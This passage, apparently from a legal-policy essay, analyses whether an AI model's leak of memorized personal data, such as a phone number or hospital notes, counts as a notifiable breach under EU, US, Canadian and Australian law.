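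If the leak consists of a name and a diagnosis, the company must look the person up, and names are often ambiguous. In *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, the journalist Matt Novak describes asking a chatbot for another phone number of his in California. It gave him the number of a different Matt Novak in the Los Angeles area. *Dear Chatbots*, by Justin Sherman of the privacy group EPIC (2026), describes a test by the website Futurism in which the chatbot Grok gave correct, current home addresses for at least 10 of 33 private people. These tests show how well chatbots look people up, not what models memorize, and a careful human investigator would probably do better. Still, they suggest that a name alone is an unreliable basis for sending a letter.

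Better matching takes more information, such as a person's age, employer or previous addresses. To warn someone that a model has memorized their phone number, a company might have to compile a fuller file on them than it had before. The tools to do this are now easy to get. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) describes using AI agents to re-identify participants in interviews released by Anthropic. The paper withholds their identities, and the problem was reported to Anthropic's privacy team. It treats such identification as a privacy attack, and a company that used the same method to send warnings would be intruding in much the same way.

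Under Article 11 of the GDPR, as the EDPB restates it, a controller whose processing doesn't require it to identify people need not collect extra information about them solely to comply with the regulation. Rights such as access, correction and erasure then don't apply unless the person supplies information that lets the controller identify them. Article 11 doesn't forbid a controller to contact someone it can already identify.

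In practice, this means the individual has to contact the developer first. The woman in case A could send the developer her name and number and ask it to check, but only if she already suspected a leak. The hospital in case B couldn't use the same argument, because it has to know who its patients are to treat them.

Errors can accumulate quickly. Suppose a tester extracts 1,000 strings that look like personal records, and a company sends one letter for each. If 800 of the strings are genuine and the company matches 70 percent of those to the right person, only 560 of the 1,000 letters are addressed to someone whose data leaked.

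Correct letters = 1,000 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 560

Of the other 440 letters, 200 are about records that the model made up. The remaining 240 are about real people but go to somebody else, so the people concerned still don't know, and a stranger may have learned something about them.

The developer could avoid the first kind of error by checking every string against its training data. It would then send 800 letters, of which 240, or 30 percent, would go to the wrong person. It could also send letters only when it was confident of a match. If it was confident about 400 people and right about 95 percent of them, it would send 380 correct letters and 20 wrong ones. But it would not notify 180 people who would have received correct letters in the larger mailing.

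The estimate of 800 genuine strings may also be too high. Makhlouf and colleagues warn that a model asked to continue the words "please send an email to" almost always writes something that looks like an address, whether or not the address exists. If only 20 of the 1,000 strings were genuine, and the company again matched 70 percent of them to the right person, 14 letters would go to the right person and the other 986 would not.

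### When telling people takes disproportionate effort

European law already has a test for whether a company must contact large numbers of people it has never dealt with. Under Article 14 of the GDPR, an organization that obtains personal data from somewhere other than the person must normally inform that person. Article 14(5)(b) makes an exception if this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) opened a consultation on draft guidelines for applying this to AI training. The guidelines cover telling people that a company has scraped their data, whether or not a model has memorized any of it. They don't cover when a company must tell someone about a leak.

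To use the exception, a company must weigh the effort of informing people against how not being informed would affect them. It should consider how many people there are, how old the data is and what safeguards the company has adopted. It makes this assessment for the dataset as a whole, not for each record. The EDPB adds that companies shouldn't routinely rely on the exception unless they are processing data for archiving in the public interest, research or statistics.

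Two of the EDPB's examples show when a developer might have to inform people individually. In one, a developer collects a very large amount of text from social media pages and discussion forums, going back 20 years. The text contains no direct identifiers, and the developer has no link to the thousands or millions of people who may appear in it. Informing each of them would take disproportionate effort, so the developer posts a notice on its website instead. It also takes protective measures, such as excluding pages that directly identify people.

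In the other example, a company fine-tunes a model on the past two years of discussions in a closed group of 5,000 people. The company has the members' full names, email addresses and participant numbers. Informing them would not take disproportionate effort, so the company should inform every one of them.

Case A falls between the two. The woman's post is old and part of an enormous dataset, as in the forum example, but it includes her name and mobile number, so the developer in that example would have left her page out. A developer that kept it can't simply rely on the example, but it wouldn't necessarily have to write to her either, because the test applies to the dataset as a whole. Case B is outside the guidelines, which don't cover an organization's use of its own data, but in practice the hospital is in much the same position as the company with 5,000 email addresses.

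A company that relies on the exception must make the information public instead. The EDPB recommends that, where possible, the company publish a searchable list of the addresses of the pages it scraped, with the dates it collected them. The woman could then find out that the developer had scraped her forum, but not that its model could output her number.

Lawyers writing on Privacy World, a blog of the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, doubt that public information of this kind achieves much. They describe the website notice as "addressed to everyone and, in practice, read by no one", but offer no figures on how many people read such notices. They object more broadly that the EDPB admits companies may not know whose data they have scraped, yet imposes duties that assume they do. They would rather it had asked what transparency can still achieve when individual notice is unworkable. They overstate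 how narrow the exception is, saying the EDPB essentially reserves it for archiving, research and statistics. The forum example applies it to an AI developer without mentioning any of these purposes.

A similar weighing could favor notifying people after a leak. Writing to millions of people because a company scraped their posts is a huge task, and most of them may never be affected. A leak might involve ten people whose phone numbers a chatbot has already given to strangers, so the company would have far fewer people to find and a stronger reason to find them. The EDPB's draft doesn't make this argument, but it would be hard to justify not telling those ten people merely because millions of others were in the training data.

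### Facebook's decision not to notify 533 million users

Facebook faced a comparable choice in April 2021, though the leak involved ordinary account data and no AI model. Information on 533 million users, including phone numbers, Facebook IDs, full names, locations and birth dates, had reappeared online as a free download (Barr and Wagner, 2021, *Facebook data on 533 million users reemerges online for free*). Facebook said that "malicious actors" had scraped the data before September 2019 by abusing a tool for synching contacts (Newshub, 2021, *Facebook does not plan to notify the half a billion users*). It had not notified the people affected and did not plan to.

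Slashdot's *Facebook Does Not Plan To Notify Half-Billion Users Affected by Data Leak* (2021) reports a spokesman's explanation that the company was not confident it knew which users it would need to notify. The spokesman said it had also considered that users could not fix the problem and that the data was publicly available. ABS-CBN's version of the story added that the data contained no passwords and no financial or health information. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, Facebook's lead regulator in the EU, had contacted the company about the leak and complained of receiving "no proactive communication".

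Uncertainty about whom to notify is a better reason for an AI developer not to notify people than it was for Facebook. The records contained Facebook IDs, and Facebook could message its own users. Some people may have closed their accounts, and the published file may not have included everyone whose data was scraped, but Facebook could presumably have reached a large share of those affected. The developer in case A has no ID or account for the person. The hospital in case B has the patient's identity and address, so it couldn't give this reason.

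The argument that people can't fix the problem is weaker for a chatbot that a company runs itself. Facebook could close the hole in its contact tool, but it couldn't recall copies that strangers had already downloaded. The EDPB accepts that a developer can't easily delete personal data from a trained model either. But the developer can filter the chatbot's answers, and a woman who knows that the chatbot gives out her number can ask for a filter. The argument is stronger for an open model, because the developer doesn't control the copies that other people run. Even then, she could change her number or be more wary of unexpected calls. Facebook's users could also have watched for suspicious calls and messages, so the argument was never a complete reason for not telling them.

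Facebook's last reason, that the data was already public, applies to much of what models memorize from the web, including the forum post in case A, but not to the clinic notes in case B. Even for public data, this reason overlooks the effect of gathering scattered details in one place. ABS-CBN's report noted that the collated Facebook data could be valuable for hacking and other abuse. A chatbot can likewise save a stranger the work of finding an old forum post, and the woman who wrote it may have forgotten that it is still online.

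## Whether European law counts a model leak as a notifiable breach

The GDPR has no specific rule for model leaks, so notice is required only if a leak meets the general definition of a personal data breach. Article 4(12) defines this as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data "transmitted, stored or otherwise processed", or to unauthorised disclosure of or access to that data. For a model leak to qualify, a breach of security must therefore have led to unauthorised disclosure of or access to personal data.

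Regulators and scholars have argued at length about whether a model contains personal data. They have said much less about the requirement of a breach of security, which is probably the bigger obstacle to treating a model leak as a notifiable breach.

### Whether a model contains personal data

*Large Language Models and Personal Data*, a discussion paper from Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), argues that a language model stores no personal data. Before training, software cuts a name such as "Mia Müller" into tokens ("M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller") and turns each one into a number. Training then adjusts how likely one token is to follow another. The paper contrasts tokens with IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers, which the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data and which all point to a particular person or to something that belongs to one. It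 argues that "ller" often following "Mü" reflects a pattern in German and reveals nothing about Mia Müller.

The HmbBfDI also doubts that extraction changes this. Under the court's case law, information is personal data only if someone could identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. Extraction takes expertise, and confirming a match requires access to the training data. If extraction involves defeating a developer's safeguards, it may also be illegal in Germany.

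This position is limited, because the paper accepts that the GDPR covers a chatbot's output. It would rule out notifying someone about a memorized phone number that nobody has seen, but not about a number that a chatbot has given to a stranger. The definition of a breach also supports notification in the second case, since it covers data that a company processes without storing.

Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) argue in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* that if people can retrieve personal data from a model, the model is itself personal data. On their view, anyone who stores, shares or fine-tunes such a model is processing personal data. They consider the format of the information irrelevant. A JPEG or MP3 file, for example, is personal data if it identifies someone, even though nobody can read it without software.

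This seems the better answer to the argument about tokens. A text file also breaks a name into units that occur in many other files, and what matters is whether the name can be recovered from their arrangement. In case A, where a chatbot gives a woman's mobile number to a stranger, what matters is that the model assigns a high probability to her ten digits when they follow her name, not how often a 4 follows a 7 in general.

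Nolte and colleagues' example is less persuasive. They show that GPT-J, an older open model, completes a sentence about the US president's last name with "Trump". They chose a famous person to avoid exposing a private one, but a model's recall of a fact repeated on millions of pages is poor evidence that it would recall a number posted once on a forum. They also accept that each model needs its own assessment, although they call the standard for being free of personal data "a very high bar to clear".

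In December 2024, at the Irish authority's request, the EDPB adopted *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, which accepts that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even though the model holds no separate records. Under the opinion, a model counts as anonymous, and so falls outside the GDPR, only if there is an "insignificant" likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, intentionally or not. This must hold for every person whose data went into training.

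When regulators assess whether a model is anonymous, they have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else, including people who were never supposed to have access, is reasonably likely to use to identify people from it. They take into account cost, time, available technology and the setting in which the model is used. A model that only a few employees can use may therefore need less testing to count as anonymous than one open to the public. A model designed to give out personal data from its training set can't count as anonymous.

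The opinion sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant". The chance that a model reveals a particular phone number depends on how often people ask questions that could produce it, so the same model could meet the standard with a few such questions a year and fail it with thousands a day. Google's tests on evenly sampled training text can't show that the likelihood is insignificant for every person.

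This test also shows a weakness in the HmbBfDI's argument about effort. The attack that Nasr and colleagues ran on ChatGPT cost little money, and the laborious part was confirming the matches, which is the kind of effort the Hamburg paper refers to. But a stranger who gets a woman's phone number from a chatbot can easily confirm it by calling her.

### How a developer is supposed to check

France's regulator, CNIL, turns the EDPB's test into a procedure in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). CNIL tells providers to look first for warning signs, including names and addresses in the training data, duplicated or unusual records, many parameters relative to the amount of data, fine-tuning on personal data, and published attacks on similar models. If these signs point to a risk, the provider should attack its own model, starting with the easiest methods. A provider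 may still need to test a model that shows no warning signs.

In one of the CNIL's examples, which closely resembles case A, an organization trains a language model on huge public datasets without altering their content. The CNIL concludes that the organization must run attack tests. Case B, the hospital model fine-tuned on clinic notes, also shows several of the warning signs. Restricting the model to hospital staff lowers the likelihood of extraction, but the CNIL says restricted access doesn't by itself make a model anonymous.

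The CNIL says that even if a model fails the anonymity test, use of a product built on it can sometimes fall outside the GDPR. The product must have strong safeguards, such as output filters, and the provider must have tested it against attacks and documented the results. A developer could rely on this for its chatbot, but if the chatbot gave out someone's phone number, the leak would be evidence against the developer's claim that leaks were too unlikely to matter.

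### The argument that leaks are rare

Some critics think regulators are wrong to compare models to databases. In *LLMs Are Not Databases*, a paper from the International Center for Law and Economics, Stout (2026) argues that models don't keep retrievable records, rarely memorize personal information, and pose a privacy risk mainly through their outputs. Stout adds that people with a large online presence are most exposed, and that many outputs that look like personal data are made up or come from a web search. Stout argues that treating all such outputs as leaks would discourage useful products without preventing much harm.

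Stout analyzes US law, where liability usually depends on disclosure or misuse, so the analysis doesn't settle what the GDPR means. Stout's claim that memorization is rare is relevant to the EDPB's test, but one of the figures behind it is misleading. Stout derives a rate of about 0.1 percent from the passages that Carlini and colleagues confirmed as memorized in GPT-2's output, but they checked only a small part of that output, so the figure is a minimum. Stout also lists addresses and phone numbers among the kinds of text that models reproduce most easily. A low average rate would not satisfy the EDPB's test anyway, because the test has to hold for each individual.

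EU governments now seem to assume that models can hold personal data. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a May compromise text on a package of changes to EU data law, acknowledges that personal data "may in some instances be retained" in a model. It would let developers train on data that incidentally includes sensitive details, such as health information, if they take steps to keep such details out. A developer that finds sensitive data in its model would have to erase it. If erasing it would mean re-engineering the model, the developer would instead have to keep the data from shaping outputs or reaching third parties. The HmbBfDI's position would be hard to maintain alongside such a law.

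For breach notices, the dispute matters most when someone steals a model. Suppose a thief copies the hospital's fine-tuned model in case B. If the model contains patient data, the hospital has suffered an ordinary breach, much as if the thief had taken the notes. If it contains only abstract numbers, the hospital has lost software and has no breach to report until somebody extracts the notes from the model. Both sides agree that the GDPR applies to a chatbot's output once it has shown real personal data to a user.

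### Whether a model that works as trained can breach security

When a chatbot outputs a memorized phone number, the software is picking probable tokens as usual, and nobody has broken into anything. One can therefore argue that the company's mistake came earlier, when it trained on the number without a valid legal basis or collected more personal data than it needed. On this view, the company processed data unlawfully but owes no breach notice. A regulator could fine it or order changes, and the person whose number was output could object or demand erasure, but without a notice they would have no particular reason to do so.

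KC and colleagues describe two views of memorization. In the first, memorization is itself processing that needs a legal basis, and extraction is a further act of processing. In the second, memorized data that nobody has obtained is like data in a system that nobody has breached, and the company's duty is to make a leak less likely. They take a middle position, in which memorization needs a legal justification and the harm grows as the data becomes available outside its original setting. Their comparison with an unbreached system supports the case for notices because it implies that a successful extraction is the breach.

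Security under the GDPR also covers more than keeping intruders out. Article 5 requires controllers to protect personal data against unauthorised processing and accidental loss, and Article 32 requires them to consider the risk of unauthorised disclosure when they choose safeguards. European regulators treat an email sent to the wrong person as a personal data breach, even though nobody attacked the sender and the email program worked as intended. A chatbot giving private details to the wrong person is a similar case.

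The comparison fits case B well. The hospital lets only the staff treating a patient read her notes, and the model showed them to someone else. If a badly configured folder had exposed them, the hospital would have a breach, and it is hard to see why it should matter that they came from a model's parameters instead.

The comparison with a misaddressed email fits case A less well, because the developer never had an intended recipient for the woman's number. It scraped a public page and built a program that answers anyone. To call the answer a security failure, a regulator would have to identify a safeguard that failed or should have been there.

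European regulators and lawmakers have described safeguards that could count as security measures for a model. The EDPB's opinion discusses measures that make it harder to obtain personal data through queries, and the CNIL lists "guaranteeing the security of the model" among the duties of a provider whose model isn't anonymous. The Council of the EU's May text mentions technical measures against "regurgitation, data leakage". If a developer installs a filter to block private phone numbers and the filter lets one through, it is natural to call that a "breach of security".

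A leak can be a breach even if the developer never installed a filter. Otherwise, the developer would escape a duty to notify that a more careful competitor would owe, which can't be the law's purpose. A company that leaves customer files on a public server without a password has a breach even though nobody had to bypass any security, and a chatbot that needed a filter and had none is in a similar position. Whether it needed one depends on how likely and how harmful a leak was.

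In the Hamburg paper, the HmbBfDI supports its claim that the model stores no personal data by describing extraction as an attack that may involve illegally overcoming technical protections. But the more an extraction resembles an illegal attack on a protected system, the more clearly it is a breach of security if it succeeds.

Official guidance has not settled whether a model leak is a notifiable breach. The Irish authority asked the EDPB about anonymity, legal bases and the effects of unlawful training, but not about breaches. Italy's decision on OpenAI doesn't help much either, because the breach in that case was a leak from the service rather than from the model.

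### Memorized, extracted or shown to a user

The outcome depends on whether anyone has received the data and, if so, who. The table gives what seems the best reading of the definition for each situation.

| | Memorized, but nobody has obtained it | Extracted by an outside researcher | Shown to an ordinary user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Disputed; under the EDPB's test, depends on how likely extraction is | Yes, if the output is about a real person | Yes, if the output is about a real person |
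| Breach of security | Probably not | Arguable, and more so if the researcher got round a safeguard | Likely in case B, arguable in case A |
| Unauthorised disclosure or access | No | Yes, unless the company agreed to the test | Yes in case B, disputed in case A |

Memorization alone does not meet the definition, which requires a security failure that has already led to loss, disclosure or another listed result. A developer that finds the woman's number while testing its own model has not had a breach either, since its testers have permission to look. Its general duty of security would require it to fix the problem, but the breach rules would not require it to tell her until someone outside has received her number. The developer ought to search its logs in case this has already happened.

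An outside researcher's access is unauthorised unless the company has invited outside testing. A researcher who masks the details and deletes the data poses little danger to the people concerned, so the company might not have to report the leak. But the researcher's success shows that others could have obtained the same data, and the company would have to consider whether anyone had.

An ordinary user has permission to use the chatbot, but not to receive a stranger's details. Case A is difficult because the woman posted her number publicly. Nolte and colleagues point out that personal data remains personal data after publication, but a company could argue that it disclosed nothing the user couldn't have found with a search engine. That argument, like Facebook's similar one, is weaker if the data was hard to find, and weaker still if she has deleted the post.

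The EDPB notes that models can produce inaccurate personal data by statistical inference, so a made-up phone number attached to a real woman's name may still be personal data about her. She could complain that it is inaccurate, but the company has not leaked her number. If the made-up number happens to belong to someone else, that person may get unwanted calls even though the model memorized nothing about them.

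### When the regulator and the individual must hear

If a model leak is a personal data breach, Article 33 requires the controller to report it to the regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. The only exception is for breaches that are unlikely to pose a risk to people's rights and freedoms. The controller must explain any delay beyond 72 hours and can send details in stages. It must also keep a record of every breach, including those it doesn't report, so that the regulator can check its decisions.

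The 72 hours start when the controller becomes aware of the breach, which regulators generally take to mean reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. A suspicious string in a log isn't enough on its own. For a model leak, the controller has to find out whether the output was memorized, fetched from the web or made up, and whether it concerns a real person. It may investigate briefly before the 72 hours start, but it can't delay the deadline by choosing not to investigate.

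Article 33 requires a processor to tell the controller about a breach without undue delay, but this rule may be of little help with model leaks. In the EDPS's example of a recruitment tool built on an outside company's language model, that company was neither controller nor processor for the tool's development. If the company discovered that its model was giving out memorized phone numbers, Article 33 might not require it to warn the institutions that use the tool.

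Article 34 sets a higher threshold for telling the individuals themselves. The controller must do so without undue delay, but with no deadline in hours, if the breach is likely to result in a high risk to their rights and freedoms. The notice must describe the breach in clear and plain language and include its likely consequences, what the controller has done about it, and whom to contact.

The level of risk depends on the person as well as the data. One stranger learning a mobile number is a nuisance for most people but could be dangerous for a woman hiding from a violent former partner, and the developer in case A probably has no way of knowing whether the woman affected is in that position. In case B, health information is sensitive and the patient may know the employee who saw it, but the employee presumably has a duty of confidentiality. The hospital would have to weigh these facts,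 and another hospital might reach a different conclusion.

Even when the risk is high, the controller does not have to notify individuals in three situations. One is when it has already made the data unreadable to outsiders, for instance by encrypting it. A hospital whose model had been stolen couldn't claim that storing patient notes as parameters makes them unreadable, because anyone able to run the model can prompt it for the notes. The HmbBfDI also rejects the comparison with encryption, reasoning that no key restores the complete training data.

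The controller is also excused if it has since taken measures that mean the high risk is no longer likely to arise. After a model leak, the obvious measure is an output filter. If the only person who received the data was a researcher who has deleted it, a filter that reliably blocks the number may be enough. If the chatbot has given the number to strangers, a filter prevents further leaks, but those strangers may still have it. Filters also fail, and they don't cover copies of an open model on other people's computers. So a developer that relies on this exception should be able to show who has already received the data and that the filter withstands attempts to bypass it.

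The remaining exception applies when notifying each person would take disproportionate effort. The controller must then make a public announcement, or do something similar that informs people equally effectively. This condition is hard to meet for a model leak. A statement that "a small number of phone numbers" appeared in a chatbot's answers would not tell the woman in case A that hers was among them, and naming her would make matters worse.

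If the controller has not told the people affected, the regulator can assess the risk itself and either order the controller to tell them or decide that one of the exceptions applies. The regulator can do this only if it knows about the breach, so the rules on reporting to regulators also matter to individuals.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, proposed in November 2025, would make two main changes to breach reporting. It would set a high-risk threshold for reports to regulators and a 96-hour deadline. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on October 21, 2026. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a report in a German trade publication, the Council supports both changes. It rejected the Commission's plan for a single EU reporting point and wants one in each country.

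None of this is law yet. Negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Two of Parliament's committees published a joint draft report in June, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). *Ranking* (2026), by the Austrian privacy group noyb, counts more than 1,000 proposed amendments on the GDPR and electronic privacy rules. Parliament does not appear to have voted since the Council's agreement, and KIberblick expects it to settle its position in February 2027. The 72-hour limit and the lower threshold therefore still apply.

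The extra 24 hours would make little difference because a developer can already report in stages while it finds out whether a leaked number is real.

The higher threshold matters more, because the same judgment would decide whether the regulator hears of a breach and whether the individuals do. Suppose a company records 100 breaches in a year and judges that 40 pose no real risk, 50 pose some risk and 10 pose a high risk. Today it reports 60 to the regulator and, unless an exception applies, notifies the people affected by 10. The regulator can review the other 50 and order a notice if it thinks the company underestimated the risk. Under the Council's position, the company would report only the 10, so the regulator would no longer receive reports of the 50 breaches that the company had decided people didn't need to know about.

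In its May text, the Council of the EU justifies the change as a way to reduce the burden on companies while still giving regulators the information they need. Regulators with fewer minor reports to read might examine serious ones more closely. They could still review a company's decision to rely on an exception, since the company would have to report a high-risk breach to them even if it didn't plan to tell anyone else. The May text also keeps the duty to document every breach. But regulators have to ask for those records, and they may have no reason to ask without a report or a complaint.

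The same text provides for a common reporting template and a common list of circumstances in which a breach is likely to pose a high risk. The EDPB would draw up both and review them at least every three years, and the breach provisions don't require it to consult the public on either. The list would also guide decisions about telling individuals. If the list covered personal data in a model's output, it could settle much of the uncertainty about risk, but it couldn't establish that such an output is a breach of security.

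Complaints are an unreliable substitute for reports when a model leaks. A customer whose bank account is emptied may suspect a breach and contact the regulator, but the woman in case A sees only unexplained calls. The developer has the logs and training data that could explain them. If the developer decided that giving out her number posed some risk but not a high one, it would have to report the leak under current law, assuming the leak counts as a breach. Under the Council's position, it would only have to record that decision in its own files.

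## When US, Korean and other laws would require a notice

In Europe, the main difficulty is deciding whether a model leak involves a breach of security. Under US state laws, that question often does not arise, because the laws protect only certain types of data. These types do not include the contact details that researchers have most often extracted from models.

### California's list of protected data

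SB 446, signed in October 2025, set the current text of California's breach statute, section 1798.82 of the Civil Code. A business that owns or licenses computerized personal information must notify a California resident if it knows or reasonably believes that an unauthorized person has acquired that resident's unencrypted data. The business has 30 days from when it discovers the breach or hears about it from someone else, so a researcher's email could start the 30-day period. The statute allows extra time to determine the scope of the breach, which could matter after a model leak because the developer has to work out whether the output was memorized and whose information it is.

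The statute defines personal information as a person's name combined with at least one listed item. These items include social security numbers, numbers on government documents such as passports, financial account numbers with the code needed to use them, medical and health insurance information, genetic data, biometric data used to confirm identity, and records from license plate readers. A username or email address also counts if it comes with a password or security answer that opens the account.

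The list does not include phone numbers or home addresses. In case A, a chatbot gives a stranger the mobile number that a woman once posted on a forum. The developer therefore owes her no notice under this statute, no matter how many strangers receive the number. The statute also would not have required notices for the hundreds of email addresses and phone numbers that Nazare and colleagues extracted from small open models.

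Posting the number publicly did not take it outside California's statute, because the exclusion for public information covers only information lawfully released from government records. If she had also written on the forum, under her own name, that she had epilepsy, the exclusion would not apply to that either. The post would contain medical information, which the statute defines to include a person's "mental or physical condition". Iowa's statute has a broader exclusion for information lawfully obtained from publicly available sources, which might cover the same post.

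Even then, she might not receive a letter. California defines a breach as an unauthorized acquisition of data that compromises the security, confidentiality or integrity of personal information the business maintains. A developer could argue that a public post has no confidentiality to compromise. It could also argue that it doesn't own the post, because a business that merely maintains someone else's data must notify the data's owner. The statute doesn't specify who owns a fact about a person's health that a company has scraped from a forum.

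Case B, in which a hospital's model shows part of a patient's notes to an employee who isn't involved in her care, easily satisfies the list. But the statute makes an exception when an employee acquires data in good faith for the business's purposes and nobody misuses it or discloses it further. The exception would probably cover an employee who was drafting a letter about someone else and stopped reading. A separate California rule requires licensed hospitals to tell patients about unauthorized access within 15 business days.

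Other states' lists differ in detail. North Dakota's, for instance, includes dates of birth. Many states also excuse a business from notifying people if it concludes that harm is unlikely. These statutes share the basic design of California's original law, which lawmakers wrote with identity theft in mind. A name and phone number alone are of limited use to someone trying to open a bank account, though they may be enough for a stalker.

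### What AB 1008 changed

California's AB 1008 provides that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that can output it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2024, and it took effect on January 1, 2025, according to EPIC's *California Legislative Session Roundup*.

An earlier draft of the bill, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed, referred to "the model weights of artificial neural networks". By July 2024 the bill referred instead to AI systems "capable of outputting personal information", according to a memo from the state's privacy agency, the CPPA (2024). The change matters because a company can add a filter to a model without altering its weights. If the filter reliably blocks a phone number, the company could argue that the system as a whole can't output it, even though the model has memorized it.

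The technology trade association CCIA (2024) called the new wording "inaccurate and misleading" and objected that the bill didn't define an AI system. *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, an analysis by Francis, Do and Gray for the Future of Privacy Forum, describes the act as applying existing consumer privacy rights to generative AI but finds ambiguities in it.

AB 1008 does not change when a company must send a breach notice. BillTrack50's *CA AB1008* shows that the bill amended only section 1798.140 of the Civil Code, which contains the definitions for the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA). The breach notice statute has its own definition of personal information, which doesn't mention AI. Even the part of the CCPA that lets people sue after certain breaches takes its list of data types from another statute.

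AB 1008 could still influence how courts read the breach statute. The CPPA says the amendment underscores that personal information can exist in various formats, which suggests that the legislature was clarifying the law rather than extending it. If a thief copied the hospital's model in case B, a patient's lawyer could use this to argue that the model was "computerized data that includes personal information" all along. This argument wouldn't help the woman in case A, because the breach statute's list doesn't include phone numbers in any format.

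The CCPA gives people the right to find out what data a company has about them and have it corrected or deleted. This could help the woman if she already suspected a leak. But the CCPA doesn't count publicly available information as personal information, and this exclusion covers much of what people make public themselves. The earlier draft of AB 1008 would have stopped companies from using the exclusion for data gathered by mass scraping. The final version left that provision out, so a developer can argue that the CCPA doesn't cover her forum post.

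### Health records and the presumption of a breach

US health law is much closer to requiring a notice in case B. HIPAA, the main federal health privacy law, covers health insurers, hospitals and most other health care providers. Its breach rule (*Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information* in the eCFR) presumes that any acquisition, access, use or disclosure of health information that HIPAA's privacy rules don't permit is a breach. The presumption doesn't require proof that a hacker got in or that a safeguard failed.

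The hospital can rebut the presumption by showing a low probability that the information has been compromised. It must consider at least four factors: what the information was and how easily someone could identify the patient from it, who received it, whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it, and how far the hospital has reduced the risk. The hospital bears the burden of proof, so if it can't tell whether anyone else saw the output, that uncertainty counts in favor of notifying the patient.

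Before weighing these factors, the hospital would check the rule's exceptions. One covers an employee who sees information unintentionally, in good faith and within the scope of their authority, as long as no improper use or disclosure follows. In its 2009 commentary on the rule, the US health department gave the example of a billing employee who opens a nurse's misdirected email, alerts the nurse and deletes it. An employee who asks the model for a routine letter and receives another patient's notes is in much the same position, so the hospital might not have to notify that patient.

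Small changes to the facts would alter the result. If the employee had prompted the model to find out about a neighbor's illness, the access would not have been in good faith. If the employee had missed the extra paragraph and mailed the letter, the notes would have reached someone outside the hospital. The hospital would then have to rely on the four factors, and it would struggle to show a low probability of compromise because the recipient had read both a name and a diagnosis.

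A hospital could also have a breach before its model produced any output. The rule covers improper use and disclosure, so if the hospital gave identifiable notes to an outside developer without the contract that HIPAA requires, sharing them would be presumed a breach. The patients might then be entitled to a notice even if the model memorized none of the notes. If the hospital was allowed to use the notes for fine-tuning, however, memorization alone would probably not require a notice.

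The hospital must notify the patient without unreasonable delay, and no later than 60 days after discovering the breach. The breach counts as discovered on the first day that any staff member, other than the person responsible, knew of it or would have known with reasonable diligence. If an employee sees the notes on March 1 but the hospital's privacy office doesn't hear about it until April 10, the 60 days still run from March 1 and end on April 30. A hospital that uses such a model therefore needs its staff to recognize a leak and report it promptly.

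The rule applies even if only one patient is affected. If a breach affects fewer than 500 people, the hospital can wait until after the end of the year to report it to the health department, but it can't delay telling the patients until then. If an outside company runs the model for the hospital, that company must tell the hospital about the breach and, as far as possible, identify each affected patient. This closes a gap the GDPR leaves when the supplier of a model is neither a controller nor a processor.

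Health apps that HIPAA doesn't cover may fall under a separate rule from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. CustomsMobile's *Health Breach Notification Rule*, a copy of the regulations as of February 2026, defines a breach of security as the acquisition of health information from a personal health record without the individual's authorization. The definition explicitly includes unauthorized disclosures by the company itself. Unauthorized access is presumed to be acquisition unless the company has reliable evidence otherwise.

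The FTC has used the rule in cases that involved no break-in. In its first enforcement action under the rule, in 2023, it accused the discount drug service GoodRx of sharing people's health data with Facebook, Google and others. The agency's sample notices in the Federal Register include one for a company that has shared health information "without your permission". A company could adapt that sample fairly easily for a model leak.

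This rule would not apply to the hospital in case B, because it excludes organizations that HIPAA covers. It might apply to a symptom-tracking app that fine-tuned a chatbot on its users' records, if the chatbot then revealed one user's condition to another. If so, the company would have up to 60 days to tell the affected user. It would also have to name the recipient if it knew who that was and naming them posed no risk. But the rule protects information "in a personal health record", which it defines as a record managed mainly for the individual. A model's parameters don't fit that definition well, so the user would have to argue that the leak exposed information from the original record.

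The rule's reach is also open to legal challenge. When the FTC expanded the rule's definitions in 2024, commissioners Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson dissented, arguing that Congress had not authorized the agency to treat app developers as health care providers. Ferguson became FTC chair in 2025.

### Canada and Australia look at harm

Canada and Australia can require a breach notice for any type of personal information, even a name and phone number, but only if the leak is sufficiently likely to cause serious harm.

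Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, PIPEDA, requires a company to notify individuals and the federal privacy commissioner as soon as feasible if a breach creates a "real risk of significant harm". Significant harm includes humiliation and damage to relationships as well as financial loss and physical injury. To assess the risk, the company has to consider how sensitive the information is and how likely someone is to misuse it.

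The GDPR leaves open whether a breach can result from a failure to establish safeguards, but PIPEDA's definition covers unauthorized access or disclosure that results from such a failure, as well as from a breach of existing safeguards. A developer in Canada therefore couldn't avoid a notice by pointing out that its chatbot had no filter, though it could still dispute that it needed one.

Australia requires notice if a reasonable person would conclude that unauthorized access or disclosure is likely to result in serious harm to "any of the individuals" concerned. A company that suspects such a breach must take all reasonable steps to finish assessing it within 30 days. If it acts quickly enough that serious harm is no longer likely, it doesn't have to notify anyone.

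Because the Australian test covers harm to any of the people affected, the size of a leak makes a difference. Suppose that each person whose number leaks has a one-in-1,000 chance of suffering serious harm, independently of the others. One leaked number is nowhere near the threshold. With 1,000 numbers, the chance that at least one person suffers serious harm is 63 percent:

P(at least one person harmed) = 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

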